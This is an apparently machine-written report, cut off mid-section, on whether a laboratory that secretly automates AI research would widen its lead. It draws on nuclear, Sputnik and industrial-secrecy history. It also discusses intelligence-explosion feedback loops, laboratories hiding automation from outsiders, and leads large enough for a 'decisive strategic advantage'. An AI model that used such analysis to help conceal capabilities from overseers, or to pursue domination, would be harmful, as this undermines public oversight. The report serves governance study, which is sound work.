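# Would a Secret Lead in AI Research Automation Grow or Shrink?

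## What a secret technological lead is and how to measure it

A secret lead is an advantage in a technology whose existence or size the holder hides from its rivals. Governments have sought such leads in weapons and codebreaking, and companies have sought them in manufacturing. Some researchers now ask whether secrecy would be more valuable in AI research automation than in those fields. In AI research automation, AI systems do some or all of the work of AI researchers and engineers. Better AI would help produce the next AI, so a laboratory that started slightly ahead might extend its lead without outsiders knowing.

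Suppose a laboratory automates much of its AI research and tells no one, while its competitors keep reading the same published papers and hiring from the same pool of people. Would its lead be larger or smaller a year later? Judging by the early Cold War, it would probably be smaller, since the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb only four years after the United States. Whether to expect something different with AI depends on how research at the laboratory works and on what "ahead" means. Changing the definition of "ahead" can be enough to reverse the answer.

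Secrecy of this kind looks feasible. Companies use their newest systems internally before they sell them, and Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, warn that substantial automation could happen without outsiders seeing it. Some companies publish figures on how much of their research AI does, but Chan and colleagues call the reporting incomplete and uneven. So the most likely case is that rivals know the laboratory automates some of its research, but not how much it automates or how much faster it now moves.

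### Hidden leads and secret methods

The concealment period is the time from the moment a lead exists to the moment rivals learn of it. It differs from the time for which a leader keeps its methods secret. Until August 1945, the United States hid the atomic bomb from the public and from most governments. After Hiroshima, everyone knew that the weapon existed and worked, and only the way to build it remained secret. The concealment period was over, though for Moscow it had ended earlier because Soviet agents had reported on the project. The American lead lasted four more years as a known lead with secret methods.

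Rivals facing a hidden lead don't know that the technology is possible, so they don't know where to invest and have no reason to hurry. The time it took to copy known technologies is therefore only indirect evidence of how long a hidden lead would last, and probably an underestimate.

*Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) describes a trade-off for states in long peacetime competitions between signaling a secret military capability to gain political advantage and concealing it to protect its usefulness in war. The paper deals with clandestine capabilities, which the Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective, because an adversary that learns of them can take countermeasures. A lead in AI research automation differs somewhat, because a laboratory's automated researchers would work just as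 well if they became public knowledge, though disclosure would change how much effort rivals make.

### Three measures of a lead

The capability gap is the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's at the same moment. The follower-pace lead is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if it kept its present pace. The clock-time lead is the time the follower will actually take to reach that level, accounting for any speed-up along the way.

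The last two measures are equal when growth rates stay constant. Suppose a leader has a software efficiency of 2 and a follower has 1, and both double every twelve months. The gap, expressed as a ratio, is 2, and by both measures the follower needs twelve months to reach the leader's current level. If the leader then secretly automates its research and doubles every six months, after a year it will be at 8 and the follower at 2. The gap will have grown to 4, and at its old pace the follower would need two more doublings, or 24 months, to reach 8. But if the follower also automates at that point, with better tools than the leader had a year earlier, and doubles every four months, it will reach 8 in eight months.

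| | At the start | A year later, just before the follower automates | Just after the follower automates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Follower-pace lead | 12 months | 24 months | 8 months |
| Clock-time lead | 12 months | 8 months | 8 months |

Over the year, the capability gap doubled and the clock-time lead fell by a third, so a report that the laboratory is "further ahead" and a report that it is "less far ahead" can both be right, depending on the measure.

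The relation behind the table has long been known in the study of economic development. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, proposed measuring inequality in years as well as in ratios. He showed that under steady exponential growth, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level equals the natural logarithm of the ratio divided by the follower's growth rate. If the growth rate doubles and the ratio stays the same, the time halves. His data on Finnish manufacturing wages show that the two measures can move in opposite directions. In 1976 men earned 37 percent more per hour than women, and women earned what men had earned seven years earlier. By 1981 men earned 31 percent more, but the lag had grown to eleven years because wage growth had nearly stopped.

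In 2019 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that the front-runner in a gradual AI transition would more likely lengthen its lead than lose it, because it could hoard its ideas and use them to find more. He withdrew the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), writing that he had conflated a lead counted in hoarded ideas with a lead counted in clock time. (DSA stands for decisive strategic advantage, Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to permit world domination.) He gives the example of two identical cars that accelerate one after the other up a ramp onto a highway. The distance between them grows, but if one entered the ramp three seconds ahead, it is still three seconds ahead at the top.

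That case assumes each project uses only its own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from published work that everyone can read, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars. The distance between them still grows a little, but the lead in seconds shrinks a great deal.

Sicherl's Finnish figures look backward: they give the time since the leader stood where the follower stands now. Published figures on AI often come in this form, because one can compute them without a forecast. The personal website of yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses exactly this rule. On its figures for June 2026 the open model GLM-5.2 matched a score that a closed model, GPT-5.4, had reached 3.4 months earlier, although by then the best closed model scored well above both. The research group Epoch AI, comparing models whose weights anyone can download with the best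 closed ones, reports the distance both ways: an average of four months since January 2026, and 8 points on its capability index, about the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. (An index of this sort has no natural zero, so its users take differences in points where the capability gap as defined above is a ratio.)

In the example above, the backward-looking figure was twelve months both at the start and a year later, even though the leader quadrupled its capability during that year. Outsiders who calculate this figure also leave out any system that the laboratory keeps to itself, because they can only test the models they have access to.

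### The feedback loop

The idea that AI could improve AI goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) argued that a machine that far surpassed every human at intellectual work could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself intellectual work. He called what would follow an "intelligence explosion".

In the modern version, as Chan and colleagues describe it, AI systems that get better and faster at research enlarge the laboratory's effective workforce, which then produces better systems, and the cycle repeats. This doesn't require a single superhuman machine. They estimate that if AI reached the level of expert researchers at about today's running costs, the chips of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such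 companies now employ.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes the feedback loop through software from the loops through chip design and chip manufacture. The software loop is the fastest, since training a new leading system takes about three months, while building a chip factory takes years. It is also the loop that a laboratory could most easily run in private, on chips it already has. Rapid and accelerating AI progress that comes from software improvements alone, on a fixed stock of chips, is usually called a software intelligence explosion.

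Automating research does not guarantee that progress will keep getting faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a toy example in which automated researchers write papers, and enough papers double the software's efficiency, so that the same chips can run twice as many researchers. If one researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling takes two papers, it takes two months. If ideas then get harder to find so quickly that the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the growing workforce needs three months and then four and a half, so progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the second takes 3 papers, which two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before. The pace stays constant if each doubling needs exactly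 twice as many papers as the last.

The claim that automation makes research faster than it was with people alone is different from the claim that this speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Progress can slow down after automation and still be much faster, for a time, than a rival's human staff can manage.

### The argument, premise by premise

With these terms in place, the case for thinking that a secret lead in AI research automation would behave unlike earlier ones comes to this:

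1. Past secret leads eroded within a few years.
2. They eroded because the lead did not speed up the leader's own next advance, while rivals could copy what the leader had done.
3. AI research automation does speed up the next advance.
4. The gain from that speed-up outruns leaks and imitation.
5. So the lead grows during the concealment period, and a shorter secret suffices to make a lasting difference.

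A handful of secret leads that lasted for decades would refute the historical claim in premise 1. The famous cases are a poor place to look for them, because a lead tends to become famous when its holder uses it or a rival visibly matches it. One that stayed hidden for thirty years may never become well known. Such leads would not help the sceptic much, because although they would undermine the contrast between AI and other technologies, they would also show that a leader can keep a lead without a feedback loop.

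Premise 2 is harder to test because it is a causal claim. Chan and colleagues point out that feedback loops existed before AI. For example, better computer chips run the software that engineers use to design the next chips. If chipmakers lost their leads anyway, a feedback loop alone does not protect a leader, and the argument depends on how strong the loop is. Chan and colleagues think AI's loop may be unusually strong, because AI systems could do a growing share of the work that produces their successors. Kokotajlo had a different explanation for why no country gained a decisive lead in the Industrial Revolution. Spies and emigrants had decades to steal ideas from a whole economy, whereas a single company might keep its ideas secret for the few months or years that matter. On this account, whether an AI lead lasts depends mainly on how well the laboratory keeps its secrets.

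Whether AI research automation speeds up the next advance is partly a question of degree. Premise 3 fails if the time that AI saves on coding is spent waiting for something else. Chan and colleagues list the possible bottlenecks: ideas that get harder to find, a shortage of chips for experiments or of data for training, tasks that AI cannot yet do, and training runs that can last three months or more. They judge the evidence on these to be mixed, and write that productivity gains so far have not reached the level that would set off an intelligence explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and universities and found them divided over whether AI will improve itself recursively at all.

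Leaks can erase the advantage from even a strong speed-up. If a fixed share of the gap escapes through theft, hiring and publication, the losses grow as the lead grows, and a thief who copies a finished model takes all the progress in it at once, however quickly the laboratory made it. A commenter on Kokotajlo's review suggested that hoarding will get easier, because spying and leaking are social activities that will not speed up as much as the technology does. Kokotajlo agreed that this would be a factor but doubted that it would be enough. A leader that hoards its technology also loses revenue from products it does not sell, and one that hides its lead forgoes the talent and investment that a known front-runner attracts. In premise 4, "imitation" has to cover more than theft and copying, because a rival can automate its own research without taking anything from the leader. The eight-month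 figure in the table came about that way.

The word "grows" in premise 5 is ambiguous, because a lead can be measured in capability or in clock time. If two laboratories run the same feedback loop a year apart, with no leaks between them, they satisfy the earlier premises on a natural reading. The capability gap between them widens, but the clock-time lead stays at one year. Whether this is enough for the conclusion depends on what the leader wants the lead for. If it needs time to act before a rival reaches some dangerous level, the clock-time lead is what matters, and secrecy has given it no extra time. If it wants to win a contest on a given day, say by breaking into the rival's networks, the capability gap matters more.

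Kokotajlo conjectured that the lead a power needs to dominate shrinks in proportion to how much technology speeds up. If a thirty-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, a lead of about 0.3 to 3 years would be enough when technology advances ten to a hundred times as fast. When a reader asked whether dominance might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in clock time, he answered "Maybe", called his model "a bit janky" and said there was probably a better one built on ideas. If the reader was right, keeping a lead secret for less time could be enough for dominance, even if the lead in clock time didn't grow.

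## How fast rivals caught up: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and Sputnik

The claim that secret leads erode within a few years rests largely on three episodes: the American leads in atomic and hydrogen bombs and the Soviet lead in satellites. After the leader's first demonstration, the rival took about four months to make a comparable one for the satellite and about four years for the atomic bomb. For the hydrogen bomb it could be nine months or three years, because people disagree about which Soviet test to count.

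### The atomic bomb

The United States exploded the first atomic device, in the Trinity test in New Mexico, on 16 July 1945. The Soviet Union exploded its own on 29 August 1949, just over four years later. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022) dates the first British bomb to 1952, the French to 1960 and the Chinese to 1964. Britain took longer than the Soviet Union even though it had sent scientists to Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb. Four years is therefore how long the fastest rival took to catch up, with an extraordinary effort.

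Soviet intelligence knew about Western work on an atomic bomb before the United States made its major commitment in September 1942, when it put General Leslie Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, sent Moscow a summary of the MAUD report, which set out what British scientists knew about building a uranium bomb. By early 1942 several agents had reported that the United States, Britain and Germany were all working on one. Soviet physicists also noticed that prominent names had disappeared from the physics journals, and guessed that those scientists were working on a bomb.

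More important information came in March 1943, when an agent, possibly the German-born physicist Klaus Fuchs, reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium, a new element that could serve as the explosive in a bomb. Soviet physicists had ruled out such reactors in 1940 because they had considered only uniform mixtures of uranium with graphite or heavy water, which slow neutrons. Once they heard that Western teams were using natural uranium, they reconsidered and almost immediately found that spacing lumps of uranium in a lattice would work. Ord estimates that key ideas from the American and British programmes reached Moscow between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

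For two years the Soviet government did little with this information. In 1943 its programme had about 20 scientists and 30 support staff. The Manhattan Project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and the United States spent more than a hundred times as much on the bomb in the three years after September 1942 as in the three years before. The Soviet Union was fighting a German invasion and had very little uranium. It also had no proof that a bomb would work at an affordable cost, and its spies could not provide any because the Americans did not yet know themselves. Ord compares this to an auction in which every bidder pays but only a high enough bid wins anything. A government that stopped halfway would lose its money and have no weapon.

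Stalin signed the order for a crash programme on 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima. The first Soviet test came four years and nine days later, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Stalin gave the programme to a committee under Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, whose organisation could supply prison labour. Bukharin, in *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70*, describes how Beria's people built closed cities that appeared on no map. By late 1947 more than 20,000 prisoners were working at the plutonium site in the Urals and about 10,000 at the weapons laboratory in Sarov. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the project, had the plutonium plant moved to a lakeside so that steam from cooling towers would not reveal it.

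Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, thinks American forecasters failed to allow for this mobilisation. In September 1948 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the probable date of the first Soviet test. Groves had considered what the ruined Soviet economy could manage under normal circumstances, but Stalin was willing to sacrifice the needs of an impoverished population to get the bomb.

Moscow received most of the detailed design information after Hiroshima. In September 1945 David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, supplied details of the implosion bomb, in which shaped explosive charges squeeze a ball of plutonium until it detonates. Fuchs provided a very detailed description in October, according to Ord. The first Soviet bomb was a copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, adapted for Soviet manufacturing.

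The American government itself published a good deal about the project. On 12 August 1945 it released the Smyth Report, an official account of how the project had separated uranium and made plutonium. Groves had commissioned it because he expected his scientists to scatter and talk after the war, and he wanted to make clear what they could say and what would send them to prison. The report left out implosion. It was useful to the Soviets mainly as a check on their agents' reports. But the first printing contained a sentence on reactor poisoning, the build-up of by-products that can shut a reactor down. The second printing left that sentence out. Soviet readers compared the two sentence by sentence and inferred from the deletion that the problem was important.

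The Soviet Union's main shortage was uranium. Groves had set up a trust to buy up the world's supply. Gordin puts its share at 97 percent of all known uranium, while Ord gives about 90 percent of the high-grade ore. A graphite reactor needed about 50 tonnes, and in 1943 the Soviets had a couple of tonnes. They found more in Germany at the end of the war, which Kurchatov said brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. They also prospected across Central Asia. Uranium turned out to be fairly common, so American control of the ore slowed the Soviets down but could not have stopped them for long.

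Building the reactors took up most of the remaining time. According to doc.surf's *Soviet atomic bomb project*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, the first Soviet reactor started up in late 1946, the first production reactor started up in mid-1948, and the first plutonium metal was produced in mid-1949. The test followed within weeks. The Soviets had a detailed description of the bomb from October 1945, so for much of those four years a lack of plutonium was what held them back, and more design information would not have helped much.

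### How much time espionage saved

The usual estimate, which Ord reports, is that spying saved the Soviets one to two years. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, give "one or perhaps two years" for the information from Fuchs alone. The historian Richard Rhodes, on whom Ord draws, prefers two, mainly because spying let the Soviets learn of the plutonium route in March 1943 rather than August 1945. If these estimates are right, the Soviets would have tested a bomb in 1950 or 1951 without spies, five to six years after the United States. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* similarly concludes that spying probably sped up the Soviet bomb, but that the country could have built one within a few years anyway.

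Russian accounts tend to give the spies less credit. Khariton and Smirnov, in *The Khariton version*, reject the claim that the intelligence services rather than the physicists were responsible for the first Soviet bomb. Both Yuli Khariton, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Sarov, and the former intelligence officers he was answering had reputations to defend. Chernyshev (2025), in *Role of Academy of Sciences in Atomic Project*, goes further, writing that the country succeeded "without any assistance", which is hard to reconcile with a first bomb copied from the American one.

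How much time an early tip saved depends on what was holding the project up. If the designers would have had to wait for plutonium anyway, receiving the design early saved them little. Rhodes's argument partly avoids this objection because it concerns the reactors. But the Soviets lacked the uranium to build a graphite reactor in 1943 or 1944, whatever they knew, and by the time they had the ore, the Smyth Report had made plutonium public knowledge. This seems a reason to favour the lower end of the range. On the other hand, the small team Kurchatov had assembled by 1943 spent two years on reactor theory that it might otherwise have spent on dead ends, and the crash programme built on that work.

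### What the monopoly amounted to

The United States had few atomic bombs during the four years when it was the only country with them. According to figures the government later declassified, the stockpile held 2 weapons in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and about 170 in 1949. Los Alamos stored the early bombs in pieces, and a large crew needed about two days to assemble one. Only specially modified bombers could carry them.

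Measured in weapons, the American lead grew after the bomb was known to work. The stockpile grew every year, and it grew most in 1948 and 1949, when Soviet reactors were already running. By the time of the first Soviet test, the United States had about 170 bombs to the Soviet Union's one.

Everyone knew that the United States had atomic bombs, but the US government guarded the size of the stockpile so closely that hardly anyone knew it had only a handful in the first two years. The secrecy probably made the lead look larger to rivals than it was.

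The Soviet Union then tried to hide that it had caught up by saying nothing about its test in August 1949. Gordin suggests that it feared an American attack before it had built up its own stock of bombs. American analysts worked out from the radioactive debris that a bomb had gone off and what type it was. When President Truman announced the explosion on 23 September, 25 days after it happened, the Soviets were astonished that he knew.

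### The hydrogen bomb and its finish lines

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb also fuses light nuclei, and modern designs have practically no upper limit on their power. The United States tested the first large one, Ivy Mike, on 1 November 1952. It released as much energy as more than 10 million tons of TNT. But it weighed about 80 tons, including refrigeration equipment to keep its fuel liquid, and no aircraft could have carried it.

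Mike used a two-stage design that Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had worked out in early 1951. A fission bomb sits at one end of a heavy case, and the fusion fuel sits in a separate capsule at the other. Radiation from the fission explosion fills the case and compresses the capsule, so the fuel burns.

On 12 August 1953, a little over nine months after Mike, the Soviet Union tested the Sloika, named after a layered pastry. Its single stage had alternating layers of uranium and fusion fuel around a core, all compressed by conventional explosives. It yielded 400 kilotons, about 20 times the Nagasaki bomb. It was small enough for a bomber to carry, and the Soviets argued, according to the Nuclear Museum, that it was ready for immediate use.

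An American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos during the war, analysed the fallout and concluded that this was not a true hydrogen bomb because fusion had supplied only about a fifth of the energy. *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017) points out that fusion's share of the energy is a poor test, because it was the same in Mike. The better objection is that the design did not scale. By mid-1954 Soviet designers had found that a Sloika small enough to deliver could hardly exceed one megaton unless they used large amounts of tritium, a scarce and expensive form of hydrogen.

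The Soviets tested their own two-stage bomb, RDS-37, on 22 November 1955, three years and three weeks after Mike. They set it to explode at half its full power, and it yielded 1.6 megatons. They dropped it from an aircraft, six months before the United States first did the same with a two-stage bomb in May 1956. That six-month lead somewhat overstates the Soviet position, because the Americans had already tested two-stage bombs light enough for aircraft to carry, in the Pacific in 1954.

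The catch-up time is therefore nine months, three years or negative, depending on what counts as catching up. Wellerstein and Geist describe a dispute in the 1950s in which each side stood to benefit from a different answer. Teller held that J. Robert Oppenheimer and others had squandered an American lead by opposing his work. Counting the Sloika as a Soviet hydrogen bomb in 1953 would have supported him, while Oppenheimer's defenders had reason to dismiss it as a dead end. The three-year figure is the useful one for estimating how long a secret method protects a leader, because it compares two bombs that work in the same way. The nine-month figure compares the effects of two different methods, which may matter more to people within range of the bombs.

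### Whether spies or fallout helped

The idea of a hydrogen bomb was never much of a secret. Soviet agents sent back a sketch of an early American design in September 1945. The next month, *The Times* of London reported a physicist's remark that a bomb a hundred times more powerful than those used on Japan was now possible. In January 1950 Truman announced publicly that the United States would pursue the weapon. The Americans did keep the two-stage design secret.

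Fuchs could not have given that away, since his last contact with the American programme was in 1946. He did pass on the earlier design, the "classical Super", in which a fission bomb was supposed to ignite a long cylinder of liquid deuterium (heavy hydrogen). American calculations had shown by the end of 1950 that it would not work. Bethe wrote in a secret 1952 history, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained in part, that every important point of the 1946 programme had been wrong, and that a Soviet programme based on it must have failed in the same way.

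But Goncharov, in *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, reports that the documents Fuchs handed over in London on 13 March 1948 described an igniter for that old design that worked by radiation implosion, the principle Teller later used to compress the main fuel. De Geer (2018), in *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb*, heard the same from a former Soviet intelligence chief, Vladimir Barkovsky, at a conference in 1996. Barkovsky said he had collected the papers himself, though Goncharov names another officer, Aleksandr Feklisov. On either account, a central idea of the two-stage bomb had reached Moscow three years before Teller and Ulam's breakthrough.

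The Soviet government acted quickly on the documents but did not show them to the new group of theorists it set up in response. Stalin received a translation in April, and by June the government had ordered official work on a hydrogen bomb and created the group, which included the young Andrei Sakharov. When Khariton asked in March 1949 for two theorists to be given the stolen measurements of how readily deuterium and tritium fuse, officials refused to acquaint "extra" people with the documents. They released the numbers on 27 April without naming the source, twelve days after an American journal had published similar data.

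Sakharov had the idea of the Sloika on his own in the autumn of 1948. The first known Soviet note on a two-stage bomb, which he wrote with Yakov Zel'dovich in January 1954, shows a fission bomb at one end of a heavy box and what looks like a Sloika at the other. Zel'dovich was one of the few physicists allowed to read the 1948 documents, so the stolen igniter may have helped. If it did, it took nearly six years, during which Soviet theorists struggled with other designs. Wellerstein and Geist find a simpler route in the Soviet records. Conventional explosives could not compress the Sloika enough, and the obvious stronger explosive was a fission bomb.

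Other writers have proposed a spy who has never been identified. Physics Today's *Did the Soviets steal the hydrogen bomb idea from the US?* (2008) reports on a book by Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman that claims such a spy worked at Los Alamos. Historians called the case sketchy but worth investigating.

Hirsch and Mathews suggest that fallout from the Mike test gave away the secret. Strong compression packs the neutrons in a bomb more densely, so heavy atoms nearby absorb many of them at once and turn into isotopes that rarely form otherwise. Mike's debris contained two elements that nobody had seen before, einsteinium and fermium. A good laboratory could have inferred from such material that something had compressed the fuel far more than conventional explosives can, which Bethe called "the key to the whole business". He thought the Soviets would have needed about three years to analyze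 the debris and build a bomb. He also said that the British, who tested their own hydrogen bomb in 1957, had got the idea by analyzing debris the Americans had given them from a 1955 Soviet test.

The British case shows that the method can work, but Hirsch and Mathews say they do not know whether the Soviets used it. Wellerstein and Geist give strong evidence that they did not. Even after Soviet scientists had their own two-stage design, they remained unsure whether American bombs worked on the same principle. They would have known if they had learned the design from Mike's fallout or from a spy. Wellerstein and Geist add that if spies had supplied the design, the security services would have had every reason to claim the credit, if only to diminish Sakharov, who became a prominent dissident.

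On present evidence, the Soviets probably reinvented the design, perhaps with a half-remembered hint from 1948. They knew the Americans had set off an enormous explosion, and that may have been all they needed to learn from the Mike test.

### Sputnik and the missile behind it

The Soviet Union put the first artificial satellite into orbit on 4 October 1957. The United States followed just under four months later, with Explorer 1 on 31 January 1958. A US Navy rocket carrying a smaller satellite had blown up on its launch pad in December.

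This lead was barely secret. In July 1955 the White House announced that the United States would launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research programme planned for 1957 and 1958. Within days the Soviet physicist Leonid Sedov told reporters in Copenhagen that his country would too. In the summer of 1957 a Soviet magazine for radio amateurs printed the frequencies Sputnik would transmit on. The Soviet government kept secret the launch date, the chief designer's name and the rocket's power. The rocket's power was the main surprise, since Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, about six times as much as Explorer 1, and a second Sputnik a month later weighed half a tonne.

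Learning how the Soviets had done it also explains little of the four-month gap. In September 1956, an army team under Wernher von Braun had fired a rocket that could probably have reached orbit if its last stage had carried fuel. It carried ballast instead because the government had assigned the satellite to the navy. The army lacked the government's approval to launch a satellite until 8 November 1957, after the second Sputnik, and launched one 84 days later.

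The intercontinental missile was the more serious contest, and the winner again depends on which milestone is used. The Soviets flew one first. The R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik, first flew successfully as a missile on 21 August 1957, fifteen months before the American Atlas first flew its full range in November 1958. But the Americans were first to put one into service. Ord dates the American missile to 1959 and the Soviet one to 1960, roughly when each country had missiles ready for use.

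The Soviet news agency had announced the R-7 flight within a week, but many people in the West did not believe it. They had some reason for doubt, because the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had hinted in November 1947 that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, almost two years before the first Soviet atomic test. A government that wants to deter an attack may claim a capability early, so rivals discount its announcements until they see a demonstration, such as Sputnik, which was visible from the ground.

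### Did the clock run during concealment or after disclosure?

The table gives each case by its finish line, with the time for which the leader kept its demonstration from the public.

| Finish line | First | Second | Catch-up time | Time hidden after the demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb test | US, July 1945 | USSR, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month | 3 weeks |
| Thermonuclear test of any design | US, November 1952 | USSR, August 1953 | 9 months | A few weeks at most |
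| Two-stage bomb test | US, November 1952 | USSR, November 1955 | 3 years | A few weeks at most |
| Two-stage bomb dropped from an aircraft | USSR, November 1955 | US, May 1956 | 6 months | Days |
| Satellite in orbit | USSR, October 1957 | US, January 1958 | 4 months | None |
| Intercontinental missile, test flight | USSR, August 1957 | US, November 1958 | 15 months | Days |
| Intercontinental missile in service | US, 1959 | USSR, 1960 | About 1 year | None |

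In every row, almost all of the catch-up time came after the achievement was disclosed. The atomic bomb, for example, was hidden from the public for only 21 of the 1,505 days between Trinity and the first Soviet test. The well-known catch-up times therefore show how long rivals took when the lead was known but the methods were secret.

The dates suggest that the American lead in building the atomic bomb grew while it was hidden, from 1942 to 1945. They give less support to the idea that it shrank once the world knew the bomb worked. The Americans made their major commitment in September 1942 and needed about 34 months to reach the Trinity test. The Soviets made theirs in August 1945, some 35 months after the Americans, and needed 48 months to test a bomb. Of the total lag of 49 months, 35 came from starting later and 14 from taking longer. The Soviets were slower even with a working example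 and stolen plans, and Gordin notes that no country since has built a bomb in less time than the Manhattan Project did.

The American lead hardly changed in clock time. The first Soviet reactor ran in late 1946, four years after the first American one in December 1942, and the first Soviet bomb came four years and six weeks after the first American one. The follower-pace lead, meaning the time the Soviets would have needed to catch up at their current pace, did change. If they had continued with 20 scientists and almost no uranium, they might not have had a bomb for decades, and this lead grew as the Manhattan Project advanced. It collapsed in August 1945, when Stalin sped up the Soviet program. The stockpile gap kept widening until 1949. The lead therefore shrank after Hiroshima only in the sense that the Soviets stopped falling further behind in effort.

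The two-stage hydrogen bomb followed a similar course. Teller and Ulam wrote up their idea in March 1951, and the first Soviet note on it came 34 months later. The Americans took 20 months to get from paper to test and the Soviets took 22, so the Soviet lag grew only slightly, to 37 months between the tests.

Secrecy does not explain the 35 months of Soviet delay before August 1945. Moscow had known of the American project since early 1942, so the project stopped being a secret from the most important rival before the American lead was properly established. The German invasion accounts for much of the delay, and doubt about whether a bomb could be built accounts for some of the rest. Evidence that the American project existed could not have settled that doubt before July 1945. The war and the doubt ended in the same month, so the dates alone are not enough to separate the two causes.

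Germany is a better test because it seems to have learned little about the American work. It held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939 and started a military project at once, months before Washington set up its first committee. By 1942 it had fallen behind, and when Allied troops arrived in 1945 its physicists still hadn't built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. The American lead over Germany therefore grew while it was hidden. Secrecy may have contributed to this, because the physicist Leo Szilard had persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements of graphite that would have corrected a German error. German scientists had mismeasured graphite's properties and concluded that it was useless for reactors, which left them dependent on heavy water from a plant in Norway that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But Soviet physicists had published the correct result in an American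 journal in 1940, and the Germans appear to have missed it.

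## Why leads shrink, and secret leads that lasted

The German bomb project did not use the correct figure for graphite even though it was in a public journal, so information that could end a lead does not always do so. The Soviets caught up through a mix of spying, public science and an enormous effort once Stalin knew the bomb worked. Their case alone doesn't show which of these matters most in general. This section covers the causes one at a time, then secret leads that lasted much longer.

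### How followers gain on leaders

People rarely look for something they believe to be impossible. In the 1960s everyone at GCHQ, the British agency that makes and breaks codes, thought it obvious that two people could not exchange secret messages unless they already shared a secret key. James Ellis recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that nobody had any incentive to look for a way around this. Then he found a Bell Telephone report from 1944. Its unknown author suggested that the person receiving a call could add noise to the line to drown out the speech for an eavesdropper, then subtract the noise at their own end. The scheme was useless in practice, but it showed that secrecy was possible without a shared key if the recipient took part in protecting the message. Ellis then needed only a few minutes, in bed one night, to prove that encryption could work this way too. Hiroshima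 similarly showed Stalin that an atomic bomb was possible.

Theft can give the follower the method as well, though not always the means to use it. The spy John Walker and his ring helped the Soviet Union learn how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. But making them required computer-controlled milling machines more accurate than any the Soviets had, according to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019). Defectors have also become less useful. An inventor such as Nikola Tesla could emigrate and take most of what he knew with him, but more than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35 fighter, and each knows only a fraction of how to build it.

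Imitation may also cost less than invention. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the "advantage of backwardness": a follower saves on research, avoids the leader's dead ends and can spend what it saves on improvements. Britain's battleship *Dreadnought*, commissioned in 1906, had the firepower of two or three older battleships. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored reports of the new design since 1903. Germany still built comparable ships within three to five years, with help from civilian firms such as Krupp, whose six-inch armour was about as effective as eight inches of British armour. When the two fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hit their targets.

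A follower may need nothing from the leader if it reads the same published science. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to scientific papers to measure how fast ideas spread through the American economy. The most common lag was about three years between universities, and between universities and firms. It was 3.3 years for science passing from one firm to another, and 4.8 years for technology. Although this science was public, others took about three years to build on it, so some of the time a follower needs to catch up has nothing to do with secrecy.

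Leads also shrink when the leader stops advancing. The United States stopped making its F-22 stealth fighter in 2011, and rivals have since been able to gain on it each year without speeding up. A leader may even lose the ability to make something it once made. By 2017, restarting F-22 production would have cost the US Air Force about $10 billion. In the 1990s and again in 2005, Americans failed repeatedly to reproduce a nuclear warhead material code-named Fogbank, which they had made in the 1980s. They had kept few records, and almost all the experienced staff had left. Recovering the process took ten years and more than $90 million.

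### How quickly company secrets reach rivals

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, based on data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally learned in detail how it worked within about a year, presumably counting from when it existed rather than from the decision.

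The figure for decisions is close to what this report calls the concealment period. If a product takes three years to develop, on these averages the firm's rivals know about it halfway through. The figure for products measures how long the method stays secret, and the United States kept the method for the hydrogen bomb secret much longer.

These numbers are useful because Mansfield surveyed firms rather than choosing famous races. But they measure when rivals knew something, and a firm that knows how a rival's process works may still need years to get it running. Firms can also report only the leaks they have noticed. A company that is about to sell a product also has less reason to hide it than a codebreaking agency has to hide its methods.

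### Public-key encryption at GCHQ

Cryptography is the closest precedent for a secret lead in software. New ciphers and new ways to break them are ideas that don't require a factory, and the agencies that work on them hide what they find.

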